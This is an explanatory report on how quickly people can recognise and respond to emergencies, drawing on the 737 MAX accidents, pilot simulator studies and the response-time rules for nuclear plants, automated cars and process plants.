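The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the FAA's figures for pilot response times. The 3-second reaction time dates from decades ago, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Test pilots also know which malfunction is coming. In FAA studies, general aviation pilots sometimes took many minutes to recognise and respond to malfunctions. A NASA study found that airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance assumes, even when they expected the event. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than 1 second, so they had little reason to assume a longer one.

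Delay can also make the remedy harder. The manual trim wheel gets heavier to turn as the aircraft speeds up and goes further out of trim. A crew that uses the cutout switches before restoring the trim electrically has to finish trimming by hand. The time required therefore grows while the crew is still working out what is wrong, and assuming a fixed reaction time does not account for this.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once might affect pilots' responses. The accidents alone cannot show how much of the delay the alerts caused. Boeing had not told airline pilots that MCAS existed before the first crash, so a crew with no other alerts might also have been slow. Testing crews in a simulator on the same trim movement, with and without the alerts, would separate the two causes. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt also stressed that the report does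 not analyse the accident pilots' actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*. The case against Boeing's assumptions does not depend on such an analysis, because all three crews, including the one that landed safely, responded differently from what Boeing had assumed.

### The FAA's response

In September 2019 the NTSB (2019) sent the FAA seven recommendations.

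| Number | What the NTSB asked the FAA to do |
|---|---|
| A-19-10 | Make Boeing consider all possible alerts wherever its 737 MAX safety assessments assume an immediate and correct response, and change designs, procedures or training where needed. |
| A-19-11 | Require the same for all other US-certified airliners. |
| A-19-12 | Notify regulators in other countries. |
| A-19-13 | Develop methods for checking assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures. |
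| A-19-14 | Write those methods into its regulations and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions it already permits. |
| A-19-15 | Develop design standards for systems that show pilots more clearly what has failed and what to do first. |
| A-19-16 | Require such systems on airliners. |

Sumwalt (2019), in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, told a Senate committee that Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash had repeated all seven recommendations. By then Boeing had developed a software update with additional layers of protection, and the FAA had set up the Technical Advisory Board, an independent team of specialists, to evaluate the redesigned system. Most of the recommendations are broader than this work on the 737 MAX, because they concern how the FAA certifies all airliners.

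In a February 2021 presentation, the FAA (2021) said it was fully committed to addressing every recommendation from expert reviews of the 737 MAX and of aircraft certification. In May 2023, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023) still thought that assumptions about flight crews and pilot response time needed work, and included them among twelve topics for its own recommendations. Neither document shows which of the seven recommendations the FAA had carried out by late 2026.

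## Events that operators have rarely or never met

The crew of Lion Air flight 610 could not have practised for a fault in MCAS, because Boeing had not told them the system existed. Much of an operator's speed in an emergency comes from recognising a situation she has met before. If the situation is new to her, or looks different from when she met it before, she may take far longer to understand it or quickly reach a wrong conclusion.

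### How experts decide without comparing options

In the 1980s, Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders about hard decisions they had made. Many said they had recognized the kind of fire and known what to do, without choosing between options. Klein based his recognition-primed decision model on these accounts.

In the model, an expert who recognises a situation knows four things almost at once: which signs matter, what is likely to happen next, what she can realistically achieve, and which action usually works. She then imagines carrying out that action. If she foresees a problem, she adjusts the plan or considers the next action that comes to mind, and she takes the first one that seems good enough. Suppose the operator with the leaking pipe has dealt with several such leaks. She sees water in the pit and a falling tank level, and thinks of closing the isolating valves. When she imagines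 closing them, she realises that a pump would then run dry, so she decides to stop the pump first, perhaps a minute after noticing the leak.

An operator who has never met such a leak has none of this knowledge. She has to work out which of perhaps hundreds of readings matter and compare explanations for them, and stress seems to impair this kind of thinking most.

Quick recognition can also be wrong when a new event looks like a familiar one. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water through it. The water level still rose in the pressuriser, a vessel that regulates the pressure of the cooling circuit. Operators had learned to avoid overfilling that vessel, so they cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the core melted. An expert can sometimes catch such a mistake, because when she recognises an event she also expects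 other signs, which she can check. If the water in the pit came from a hose, for example, the tank level should be steady.

Klein's model rests on what people remembered of their own decisions, and people can be wrong about how they reached them. It also implies that training must supply most of the accident patterns a reactor operator can recognise, because she may retire without ever dealing with a serious accident. Fire commanders, by contrast, attend many fires and soon see whether they judged them correctly.

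### Practised, seldom practised and unforeseen events

How far an operator can rely on recognition depends on whether she has practised for the event, only knows about it, or faces something nobody foresaw. The table's examples come from the invented plant.

| Event | Example | What the operator can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Known and practised | A pump stops, as in every training session. | Recognition and a well-rehearsed response |
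| Known but seldom practised | A pipe leaks. She last dealt with a leak in a simulator five months ago. | A written procedure and a partial memory of when it applies |
| Unforeseen | A pipe leaks while a faulty sensor shows the storage tank as full. | Her knowledge of how the plant works |

Many emergencies belong in the middle row. Airline crews practise emergency procedures twice a year or less and rarely use them, according to *Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2003), a presentation by NASA researchers to people from the process industries.

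Unforeseen events may become a larger share of the emergencies that remain. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review for the FAA, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) expect surprising events to become rarer and more varied as automation improves. Bainbridge's argument supports this expectation. Rarer emergencies benefit passengers but give pilots fewer chances to learn.

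### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

Pilots may fail to recognise an emergency that they know by name. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested this in an experiment they published in 2013. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society summarised it in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). Eighteen active Boeing 747 pilots flew a realistic 747 simulator. According to Diarra and colleagues, the emergencies were stalls, wind shear (an abrupt change in the wind) and an engine failure on take-off.

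All eighteen pilots responded correctly when an emergency arose the way it does in training, but they frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in ways the pilots had not met before.

The pilots evidently knew the right responses, so they most likely had trouble recognising when to use them. In a typical drill, people know what is coming and when, so they practise deciding and acting but can skip detection and most of the diagnosis. Geven concluded that people have to learn to recognise an emergency in its many forms. The unfamiliar versions may also have been harder to fly, so poor recognition may not explain every error.

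If every pilot gets a perfect score on the standard drill, an airline cannot use the drill to tell which of them would recognise a real stall. An airline that uses no other check will probably overestimate how ready its pilots are.

### Which skills fade

Even an operator who once learned to recognise a fault may lose the ability. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots in instrument flying and tested them after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills, such as scanning instruments and moving the controls, held up surprisingly well, but there was a significant decline in their cognitive skills, which include remembering the steps of a procedure, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

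Airline pilots seldom stop flying for four months, but automation does much of their flying. To see whether this has a similar effect, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots to fly a simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off (the flight director shows a pilot which control movements to make).

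Their manual flying was nevertheless mostly sound. The worst results came when they broke off a landing and climbed away. They strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases when steering by hand with the flight director and automatic thrust on, but in only 2 of 32 without the flight director. This difference makes forgotten manual skills an unlikely cause of the errors.

The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the flight. In one part of the experiment, they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, something none of them still practised. Nearly all could operate the equipment, but four read a descent from the chart, said it aloud and then did not make it, and three went below the minimum altitude for the approach. Only one of the sixteen completed the exercise without a significant error.

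The experimenters also disabled the system that warns of failed instruments and introduced three faults, with these results.

| Pilots out of 16 who | Altimeter lags | Heading indicator is wrong | All airspeed readings are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Left their altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |
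| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |

Nearly all the pilots noticed a problem, so perception was not the main difficulty. All five pilots who did not check the other altimeters left their assigned altitude, but so did seven of the eleven who did check. Some of those seven may have checked too late.

The airspeed fault resembles the one on Air France flight 447. Of the sixteen pilots, fifteen followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, but all but one of the sixteen eventually diagnosed the fault. Half set off the warning no more than twice, and the other half set it off between 4 and 13 times. A count of correct diagnoses does not show this difference. Fourteen pilots lowered the nose at the first warning, unlike the co-pilot of flight 447, but only five added thrust.

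It is less certain that these skills had faded, because Casner and colleagues had not tested the same pilots earlier and had no comparison group that had kept practising. Some of the pilots may never have been good at diagnosing odd faults. Pilots who said they practised with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the others. The researchers suspected that such practice covers only a few familiar failures, which would fit the 2013 experiment. The test was also harder than an ordinary flight, because the co-pilot had instructions not to point out problems.

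About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose thoughts strayed more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers suggested that pilots who don't monitor the automation lose skills through disuse. A simpler possibility is that pilots made more mistakes that day because they were distracted. The study had only 16 pilots, so the true correlation with navigation errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

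### When procedures fit and when they do not

A written procedure can make up for much of what an operator has forgotten or never learned. Its writers analysed the fault calmly and in advance, so she does not have to analyse it during the emergency. She needs to find the right procedure, follow the steps and check that they work.

Finding the right procedure can be the hard part, because the operator has to match what she sees to the conditions under which each procedure applies. Suppose the invented plant has one procedure for leaks, which begins when the circuit level falls, and another for water in the drain pit. The controller keeps the circuit level normal, so the leak procedure does not seem to apply. The drain pit procedure does apply, but it tells her to pump out the water, and she could follow it perfectly while the tank emptied.

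Symptoms can also fit several procedures. The crew that landed the faulty 737 MAX the day before the Lion Air crash worked through three checklists. If two procedures call for incompatible actions, the operator has to understand the situation well enough to decide which matters more, even though the procedures were supposed to make that understanding unnecessary.

Burian and colleagues note that emergency procedures generally deal with aircraft systems rather than the situation as a whole. A checklist for a failed generator, for example, may be correct and still not help a crew decide whether to finish it or land at once. In a review of incident reports, Burian and Barshi (2003) found that many complications arise in real emergencies. Incident reports probably overrepresent flights with complications, since crews have more reason to report them. But Burian reached a similar conclusion in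 *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* after also interviewing pilots, watching crews in simulators and analysing checklists. Many of the developers' expectations about how crews would use a checklist did not match what happens in emergencies.

Emergencies take extra effort partly because crews rarely practise the procedures for them, according to Burian, Barshi and Dismukes (2005) in *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations*. A crew that seldom uses a checklist has to learn its layout while dealing with the fault. Better wording helps, and so would more practice in choosing between checklists and deciding when to abandon one.

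More checklists would not solve the problem. Hancock and colleagues argue that advanced aircraft have too many possible states for if-then instructions to cover. Even 20 components that can each either work or fail have 1,048,576 possible combinations. Most of these will never occur, but nobody can predict which ones will.

Procedure writers can partly avoid the problem by starting from what the operator must preserve instead of what may have gone wrong. Nuclear plants adopted such symptom-based procedures after Three Mile Island. The operator with the leak would have instructions to keep enough water in the circuit, whatever was removing it. Pilots similarly learn to fly the aircraft first, then navigate, then communicate. These rules give people something useful to do before they understand the event. The operator still has to find the crack, however, because she will eventually run out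 of water.

### Training with unpredictable faults

After the 2013 experiment, Casner advised varying emergency drills and sometimes surprising people. Landman and her colleagues tested this kind of training in 2018 with twenty airline pilots. The pilots practised for about half an hour in a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, which was largely unfamiliar to them. Each pilot made 14 short flights with a failed engine or rudder.

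Ten of the pilots knew before each flight what would fail and practised one kind of failure at a time. The other ten began each pair of flights knowing only that something would go wrong. The experimenters mixed the kinds of failure for this group and varied the wind, the timing and the side on which an engine failed. This group took longer to identify some of the faults during practice.

All twenty then flew a circuit in which one engine lost more than half its power and the rudder later became almost useless. Unequal thrust tends to roll an aircraft towards the weaker engine, and at low speed the remaining controls cannot stop the roll. The pilots therefore had to make a landing none of them had practised, either fast or with little power from the good engine.

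| Result | Varied training | Predictable training |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed elsewhere | 1 | 4 |
| Lost control in flight | 0 | 4 |
| Average throttle on the good engine as speed fell to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |

Three pilots with predictable training responded to the roll by adding power, which made it worse. This is a large difference for half an hour of practice, and it is unlikely to be due to chance. (Three pilots in the varied group had lost roll control during practice and might have learned from the fright, but the difference in landings remained significant without them.)

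Varied training did not clearly make the pilots faster at naming the fault. They identified the engine failure after 22 seconds on average, compared with 21 for the other group. The averages for the rudder fault were 11 and 24 seconds, but only twelve pilots named it, and the difference was not significant. The benefit seems to have come from understanding how thrust, speed and control affect each other, which is closer to the second and third levels of situation awareness than to quick detection.

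The pilots also faced a fault unrelated to their practice, in which the displayed airspeed slowly fell below the true one. The two groups took an average of 118 and 136 seconds to identify the problem, which again was not a significant difference. Varied practice helped with a new problem that involved the same principles, but there is no sign that it made pilots better at handling surprises in general.

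Those two minutes are also about six times as long as the pilots took to identify the engine failure they had just practised. Part of the difference must come from the fault itself, since the false reading drifted by only 1 knot per second and would have been hard to notice at first. Still, response times measured only for practised faults would give an engineer a very poor estimate for this one.

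### How far simulators can replace experience

Most operators can experience a serious emergency more than once only in a simulator, and they clearly learn something there. But Casner's and Landman's pilots also took their tests in simulators, so the experiments are better evidence of whether skills carry over from one simulated event to another than of whether they carry over to a real one.

Simulators also reproduce some sensations poorly. In *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*, one pilot estimated that they recreate misleading body sensations convincingly only 10 to 15% of the time. This matters less for control-room operators, who work mostly from displays that a simulator can copy almost exactly.

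It is also unclear how long the benefits of simulator training last. Landman tested her pilots in the same session as their practice, so her experiment did not measure retention. If cognitive skills fade within four months, as Mengelkoch's study suggests, crews that practise every six months will spend part of that time below their best. But Boet and colleagues reported in an anaesthesia journal in 2011 that complex procedural skills lasted at least a year after one session in a realistic simulator. The rate of loss probably depends on the skill and how well people learned it, so a single refresher interval for all emergency tasks would be hard to justify.

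Full-scope simulators let nuclear crews rehearse whole accidents, but a simulated event is not unfamiliar just because the equipment is realistic. In Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment, a valve failed to close while licensed crews were testing the system it belonged to. The crews were already attending to the right part of the plant, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a crew would diagnose a fault it had no reason to expect.

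Operators have the least experience of severe accidents, which go beyond the faults that a plant's safety systems are designed to handle. ONR notes that operators know such events directly only from emergency exercises and perhaps some simulator sessions, and that the simulators' models of them are limited. A crew may therefore have practised on a simulator that behaves differently from the real plant in the same accident. Because these events are also stressful and uncertain, ONR tells its inspectors to treat with "considerable caution" any claim that operators will act early in them.

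ONR does not rule out such claims, and early action may be worth attempting even if it may not succeed. The plant's owner must show that the operators could do what the safety case claims. If the owner cannot, ONR expects a change to the claim, or to the design or operation of the plant so that safety no longer depends on that action.

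## Minimum times set by rules and standards

For faults that a nuclear plant is designed to withstand, ONR expects the plant to need no human action for approximately the first 30 minutes. For severe accidents, it relies on its inspectors' caution instead of a set time. Cars, aircraft and process plants have their own minimum times, starting at a few seconds. Most of these figures specify how long a machine must operate without human action, which can be very different from how long a person needs to respond.

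### How the 30-minute rule works

ONR expects safety systems to start automatically for any fast-acting fault, typically one that needs a response within 30 minutes. It also expects each system to have enough capacity to work without human help during that time, and the plant's owner has to demonstrate this by analysis.

The invented plant with the leaking pipe fails this test because the operator has only 22 minutes to isolate the leak and no automatic system will do it for her. The designers could add automatic valves or a larger storage tank. If the operator may start only after 30 minutes, takes 2 minutes to give the commands and the valves take 3 minutes to close, the tank must hold at least 35 minutes' worth of water instead of 25. The rule is used here to size the tank, not to predict how fast this operator would be.

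ONR acknowledges that the figure "is not based on a systematic analysis" of the time operators need. Such an analysis would give a different time for each event, depending on the plant's design and the support its operators have. The rule is based on the premise that people are most likely to make errors just after an event begins, and it is meant to keep the plant's safety from depending on what they do then.

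The evidence on stress and alarm floods gives the premise some support, but no reason to choose thirty minutes in particular. In laboratory studies, the effects of startle fade within about a minute, while the operators at Milford Haven still misunderstood the state of their plant after several hours.

The rule allows operators to act during the first 30 minutes. They may start a safety system if they see the need before it starts automatically, and they may step in if a system fails. But they should not be able to switch off or turn down a system that is responding correctly to a continuing demand. The operators at Three Mile Island did something close to this when they cut back the emergency water.

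ONR applies the rule only to design basis analysis, which tests whether the plant can withstand a defined set of faults under cautious assumptions, including that nobody does anything useful early on. Analysts who estimate the probability of an accident use realistic response times instead. A safety case may therefore give no credit in the design basis analysis to an action that an operator would probably complete after 12 minutes, but give it substantial credit in the probability estimate.

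The rule also gives the operator the 30 minutes only once, at the start of an event. If she learns at minute 28 that the cleaners never used a hose, she has to start her diagnosis again without another half-hour. The owner must still show that she has enough time for later tasks, but the rule protects her less at this point than at the start, even though this point may be just as difficult.

### When the clock starts

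The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) also uses 30 minutes, but counts from the event that starts the accident. Under ONR's principle, the count starts at the safety system's initiation. Under ONR's guide, people who model the operators' response should count from when the operators receive an indication.

WENRA's 30-minute period starts at the event and ONR's starts at its indication, so if a pipe cracks at 2:00 and the alarm sounds at 2:06, WENRA's period ends at 2:30 and ONR's at 2:36. Under WENRA's rule, a slow sensor therefore leaves the operator less time for diagnosis. ONR notes that the event and its indication often come at about the same time, so the two rules will usually agree, and they differ most for faults that automation hides.

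WENRA allows designs that need an operator to act within the 30 minutes, but the owner must justify each such action. Clear written procedures must support it, and crews must practise them regularly in a full-scope simulator. WENRA's rule covers only reactors, but ONR applies its principle to other nuclear facilities too.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is less definite. In the passage that ONR quotes, the agency's safety guide gives times only as examples: 30 minutes for control-room actions and 60 minutes for field actions, which are carried out at the equipment itself. ONR nevertheless describes the guide as requiring a minimum of 30 minutes. The IAEA wants the assumed time to be conservative, and justified and validated for the particular reactor.

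ONR has not adopted the 60-minute figure. When the control room sends someone to a valve, ONR expects the analysis to allow at least 30 minutes for detection and diagnosis, then add time for communication, travel and the work. For example, if a field operator needs 5 minutes for instructions, 12 to reach a basement and 8 to close a valve by hand, the total is 55 minutes, including the 30 for detection and diagnosis. If a leak has flooded the stairs and the detour adds 10 minutes, the total rises to 65 minutes, so an hour is too short. ONR warns that 60 minutes may be insufficient even with realistic rather than cautious assumptions.

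### From set intervals to methods in the United States

The NRC considered setting its own time criterion for operator actions. It identified the issue in 1978. At the time, if a pipe broke, operators at some plants had to switch the source of emergency cooling water by hand before a storage tank ran empty. A criterion would have forced owners to automate some of these actions.

NRC's *Item B-17* describes how the agency handled the issue. The staff used assumed failure rates to compare the benefit with the cost.

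| Who or what acts | Assumed failures |
|---|---|
| Trained operator, soon after the event, under high stress | 1 in 100 |
| Trained operator, later, under less stress | 1 in 1,000 |
| Automatic control | 1 in 10,000 |

The first two rows quantify ONR's premise, with operator errors ten times as likely in the early period, but the figures are assumptions, not measurements. They also do not indicate where a cutoff should fall, because automation is more reliable than the operator in both periods, by a factor of a hundred early on and ten later.

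The staff estimated the cost of a criterion at $72 million and gave the issue medium priority. They conceded that a more specific analysis could raise or lower the benefit-to-cost ratio by a factor of 10 to 100. In 2000 the NRC closed the issue without new requirements. It judged that better training, plant-specific simulators, symptom-based procedures and plant-by-plant risk studies had dealt with the concern. Most of these measures help operators use their time better, whereas the criterion would have taken some early actions away from them.

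The American Nuclear Society (ANS), a professional body that writes standards, published minimum times in *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994). The standard applied to accidents in which the reactor had shut down automatically. If a design gave operators at least the specified interval, analysts could take credit for their action in the safety analysis. Otherwise, the action might have to be automated. The ANS intended the intervals to allow for empirically based response times, which is a stronger claim than ONR makes for its 30 minutes. It also warned that the intervals were minimums for designers and should not be used to set actual action times in procedures or training.

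The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), instead provides criteria and methods for identifying manual actions that have a time limit, calculating and validating the times, and tracking them. This suits a country where most reactors are decades old, because owners can time real crews performing the task. Designers of new plants have no crews to time, but they can use a fixed interval before the control room exists.

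### Ten seconds in an automated car

The best-known minimum for automated cars is in *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023). The regulation covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h, and the 2023 text allows up to 130 km/h. The treaty record (United Nations, 2020) dates the regulation's entry into force to January 2021 and lists 57 parties.

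The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand and requires it to leave "sufficient time" for a safe change to manual driving. The more specific requirements concern what the car does:

- If the car knows about the limit in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must ask early enough that it could still stop before reaching it.
- If something unexpected comes up, such as roadworks, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem.
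- It goes on driving during the demand, and makes the warning stronger within 4 seconds.
- If the driver has not responded, it begins to bring itself to a stop, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began.

The 10 seconds therefore differ from the time budgets in takeover experiments. Gold's drivers would have hit the crashed cars after 5 or 7 seconds if they had done nothing. A car that meets Regulation 157 has to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent, and if the driver does nothing, it should stop with its hazard lights on. At 130 km/h the car covers about 360 metres in the 10 seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the normal upper limit for this manoeuvre, it needs another 9 seconds and about 160 metres to stop.

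The driver does not have to use the full 10 seconds. The system can hand over control once she takes hold of the wheel in response to the demand and the car confirms that she is attentive. She counts as attentive if she is looking mainly at the road ahead. A driver who grabs the wheel after 2 seconds may therefore be in control without knowing whether a van is overtaking her. In Lu's experiment, people were still getting better at judging relative speed after 12 seconds.

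Other requirements concern the driver's state before and after she takes over. The car must monitor signs that she is available, such as blinking and head movements. If it has not detected at least two signs in the last 30 seconds, it warns her, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. A film on the car's screen must stop when the demand begins, although one on her phone will continue. After she takes over, the car may help her steer and gradually withdraw that help, which could reduce the unsteadiness that Merat measured.

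The driver is not assured the minimum 10 seconds after a severe failure, such as a loss of power or brakes, because the car may begin its stopping manoeuvre at once. The car must still try to make a safe handover possible. Under the regulation, severe failures of the automated system itself are expected to be very rare.

None of this applies to driver assistance, which falls under a separate United Nations regulation, No. 171. Under that regulation, the system helps with the driving but does not completely take it over, and the driver remains responsible throughout.

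### Newer rules for automated driving

In June 2026 a UN forum approved rules for a much wider range of automated vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The rules have two versions because countries belong to two agreements on vehicle standards. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to the older agreement took part in its vote and approved the rules unanimously.

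The version under that agreement, Regulation 185, was not yet in force in early October 2026. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, according to the United Nations (2026) notice to governments. With 62 parties, 13 objections would block it. The secretary of the UN working group on automated vehicles expected it to take effect in January 2027.

The new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of cars on the road than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). ANS-58.8 had similarly changed from prescribing a time to requiring a demonstration. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle security software, explains that the rules separate systems that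 need a person as a fallback from those that don't. If a system needs one, the car must check that the person is ready before it hands over control, and must bring itself to a safe condition if nobody responds.

Much will depend on how authorities judge whether someone is ready. For the forum's November 2026 session, GlobalAutoRegs lists a guidance document on how such systems and their users interact. The Council of the European Union listed Regulation 157 among the rules the forum might amend in June, so some details of the 2023 text may have changed.

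Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a transition period long enough for the person in charge to prepare and take control, but it doesn't specify a number of seconds. It leaves the details to further rules, which the government said in 2025 it aimed to complete in 2027. Someone who has not taken over by the end of the period can become legally responsible for how the car is driven. If the period is too short, the blame falls on a person who could not yet have understood the situation on the road.

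### Pilots and process operators

Aircraft certification uses much shorter times. Test pilots wait for a set delay before correcting a simulated malfunction, and the aircraft passes if it is still recoverable. For autopilots, FAA guidance has traditionally set the delay at about 3 seconds after recognition in cruise and 1 second on approach, when the pilot is supposed to have hands on the controls.

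It is reasonable to expect a faster response from a pilot who is about to land. But the minimum times partly reflect how much delay an aircraft can withstand, which is much less close to the ground. They start only when the pilot recognizes the problem, which was a weak point in the assumptions behind the 737 MAX.

In process plants, time usually matters because a risk analysis can count an operator's response as a safeguard only if the operator has enough time to respond. Under a common method, layer of protection analysis, engineers estimate how often something goes wrong and multiply this by the probability that each safeguard fails. Suppose a pump would overfill a tank once in 10 years, the operator misses or mishandles the alarm 1 time in 10, and an automatic cutoff fails 1 time in 100. The tank then overflows about once in 10,000 years.

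The usual figure for an operator's response to an alarm is one failure in 10. This is ten times the failure rate the NRC assumes for a stressed reactor operator, partly because it also covers failures of the sensor and the alarm. Companies generally use this figure only if the operator has a minimum time to respond, commonly between 10 and 30 minutes, the alarm is clear, and the action is simple.

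A fixed minimum time creates an abrupt step in the credit given for an operator's response. With a 10-minute minimum, an operator who has 9 minutes earns no credit and one who has 11 earns full credit, although their chances of success are unlikely to differ much. The step also gives companies a reason to be optimistic about how much time the operator has. Without the operator's credit, the tank in the example overflows once in 1,000 years, and the company may have to pay for another automatic device.

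### Why the times range from seconds to an hour

| Situation | Usual minimum | What protects people in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot malfunction | 1 to 3 seconds after recognition | The aircraft's margin before it becomes unrecoverable |
| Automated car | 10 seconds, except after a severe failure | The car drives on, then stops itself |
| Alarm in a process plant | Commonly 10 to 30 minutes | The slowness of the process and any automatic safeguards |
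| Reactor control room | 30 minutes | Automatic safety systems |
| Field action at a reactor | 60 minutes in the IAEA's example | Automatic safety systems |

The speed of the process explains much of this range. A large volume of water takes a long time to drain or boil away, and designers can lengthen that time with a bigger tank. A car at 130 km/h would travel 65 kilometres in 30 minutes, so no rule could require it to handle an obstacle for that long without stopping.

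A car can usually stop, however, and this matters as much as its speed. If the car simply stops when the driver does not respond, 10 seconds may be acceptable even though many drivers need longer to understand the traffic. A car stopped in a motorway lane is still in danger, so the regulation calls for the least risky stopping place the car can reach. A reactor can shut down in seconds but then needs cooling for a long time, and an airliner in flight has no state in which it can simply wait.

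The difficulty of diagnosis also varies. ONR considers the 30 minutes particularly important for power reactors, because they are complex and many different faults can occur. A driver usually has less to work out, and a pilot whose autopilot suddenly banks the aircraft can level the wings before finding out why.

A fast machine does not make people understand a situation any faster, so a rule that allows only seconds is safe only if the person can act correctly with very little diagnosis or the machine can reach a safe state on its own. Regulation 157 mostly relies on the machine to reach a safe state. The certification delays rely on the pilot recognising the problem and responding correctly, which makes them the hardest of these figures to defend.

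### Whether fixed times are arbitrary or excessive

A fixed 30-minute minimum is useful even though the exact figure is arbitrary and 25 or 40 minutes would serve the same purpose. A designer has to choose the size of a tank years before anyone can watch a crew use it, and an early estimate of how long the crew will need could easily be wrong by a factor of two. A round number also makes it harder for an owner to cut a few minutes from an estimate to avoid paying for automatic equipment.

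Thirty minutes is excessive for some tasks. ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who only has to stop. The guide lists the circumstances in which an owner might argue that someone who diagnoses and acts on the spot needs less time: the person is directly involved in the task, gets an unambiguous signal, has little or nothing to decide and has nothing else competing for their attention; the action is simple, everything needed is at hand, and clear feedback shows whether the action worked.

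The operator with the leaking pipe meets almost none of these conditions. Closing a valve is about as simple as stopping a crane, but she first has to work out that the valve needs closing. The exception therefore covers fewer tasks than the phrase "simple tasks" suggests.

ONR is more lenient with old plants than new ones because adding automatic systems to an existing plant can be very expensive. An owner who relies on early operator action at an old plant must explain why automation is not reasonably practicable and show that the operators have enough time, with a margin for uncertainty.

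A fixed minimum time is more dangerous when it is too short, because designers may treat it as proof that the operator will succeed. ONR guards against this by making 30 minutes the earliest point at which a design may normally rely on operator action. If the analysis shows that the operator needs 40 minutes to understand the fault and plan a response, the design must not rely on operator action before then.

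## Calculating whether the time is enough

If a design relies on an operator's action, the plant's owner has to show that the operator can finish it in time. Engineers can assign a cautious duration to each stage of the response and check that the total is within the time available, or they can estimate the probability that a crew will be late. A design can pass the first check comfortably and still have too high a probability of a late response.

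### From demand to safe state

Engineers who follow ONR's guide make the first check on a timeline with seven points. Suppose the designers of the invented plant have enlarged the storage tank, so that when the alarm sounds it holds enough water for 48 minutes. The isolating valves still take 3 minutes to close, so they must start closing by minute 45. The procedure now also requires the operator to stop two pumps and check several valve positions first, so the whole action takes her 8 minutes. The figures are illustrative.

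| Point | What happens | Minutes after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The plant first needs the safety action. | −6 |
| T1 | The operator gets an indication of this. | 0 |
| Tp | She has diagnosed the problem and is ready to act. | 22 |
| T2 | The safety case may begin to count on her action. | 30 |
| Tc | She has completed the action. | 38 |
| T3 | The safety system must have started by now. | 45 |
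| T4 | The plant is in a safe state. | 48 at the latest |

The timeline contains two margins, 8 minutes from Tp to T2 and 7 minutes from Tc to T3. Both margins cover delays in diagnosis, but only the second covers delays in carrying out the action. If the diagnosis takes 8 minutes longer than expected, Tc does not move, because the operator was already due to wait until minute 30 in the calculation. A longer delay cuts into the second margin, so she could be ready as late as minute 37 and still succeed. If the diagnosis is on time but a valve does not respond, and sending a colleague to close it adds 10 minutes, she finishes at minute 48, which is 3 minutes too late.

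ONR recommends sensitivity analysis to find cliff edges, where a small extra delay turns success into failure. It also tells inspectors to consider whether the margin covers the uncertainty in the modelling. Most of that uncertainty is usually in Tp, because engineers can calculate how fast a tank empties but have to estimate how long an operator will take to suspect a cracked pipe.

The wait until minute 30 applies only to the cautious design calculation. In a best-estimate analysis, a typical crew that is ready after 12 minutes starts at once and finishes after 20.

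### US Airways flight 1549

Setting Tp to zero gives a badly misleading answer. On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 struck a flock of geese shortly after taking off from LaGuardia airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The captain ditched the Airbus A320 in the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived.

For its 2010 accident report, the NTSB used a simulator to test whether the crew could have reached a runway. Pilots who turned towards an airport as soon as they lost thrust landed successfully in 8 of 15 usable attempts. One attempt to return to LaGuardia after a 35-second delay, to allow for recognising the bird strike and deciding what to do, ended in a crash.

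The immediate turns tested only whether the aircraft could glide that far and whether a pilot could fly the manoeuvre. The pilots already knew what had happened and what they were going to do, which no crew could know at the moment of the strike. One delayed attempt is not enough to establish how many seconds a crew could have spared, but the pilots failed almost half the time even without a delay, so the margin was very small.

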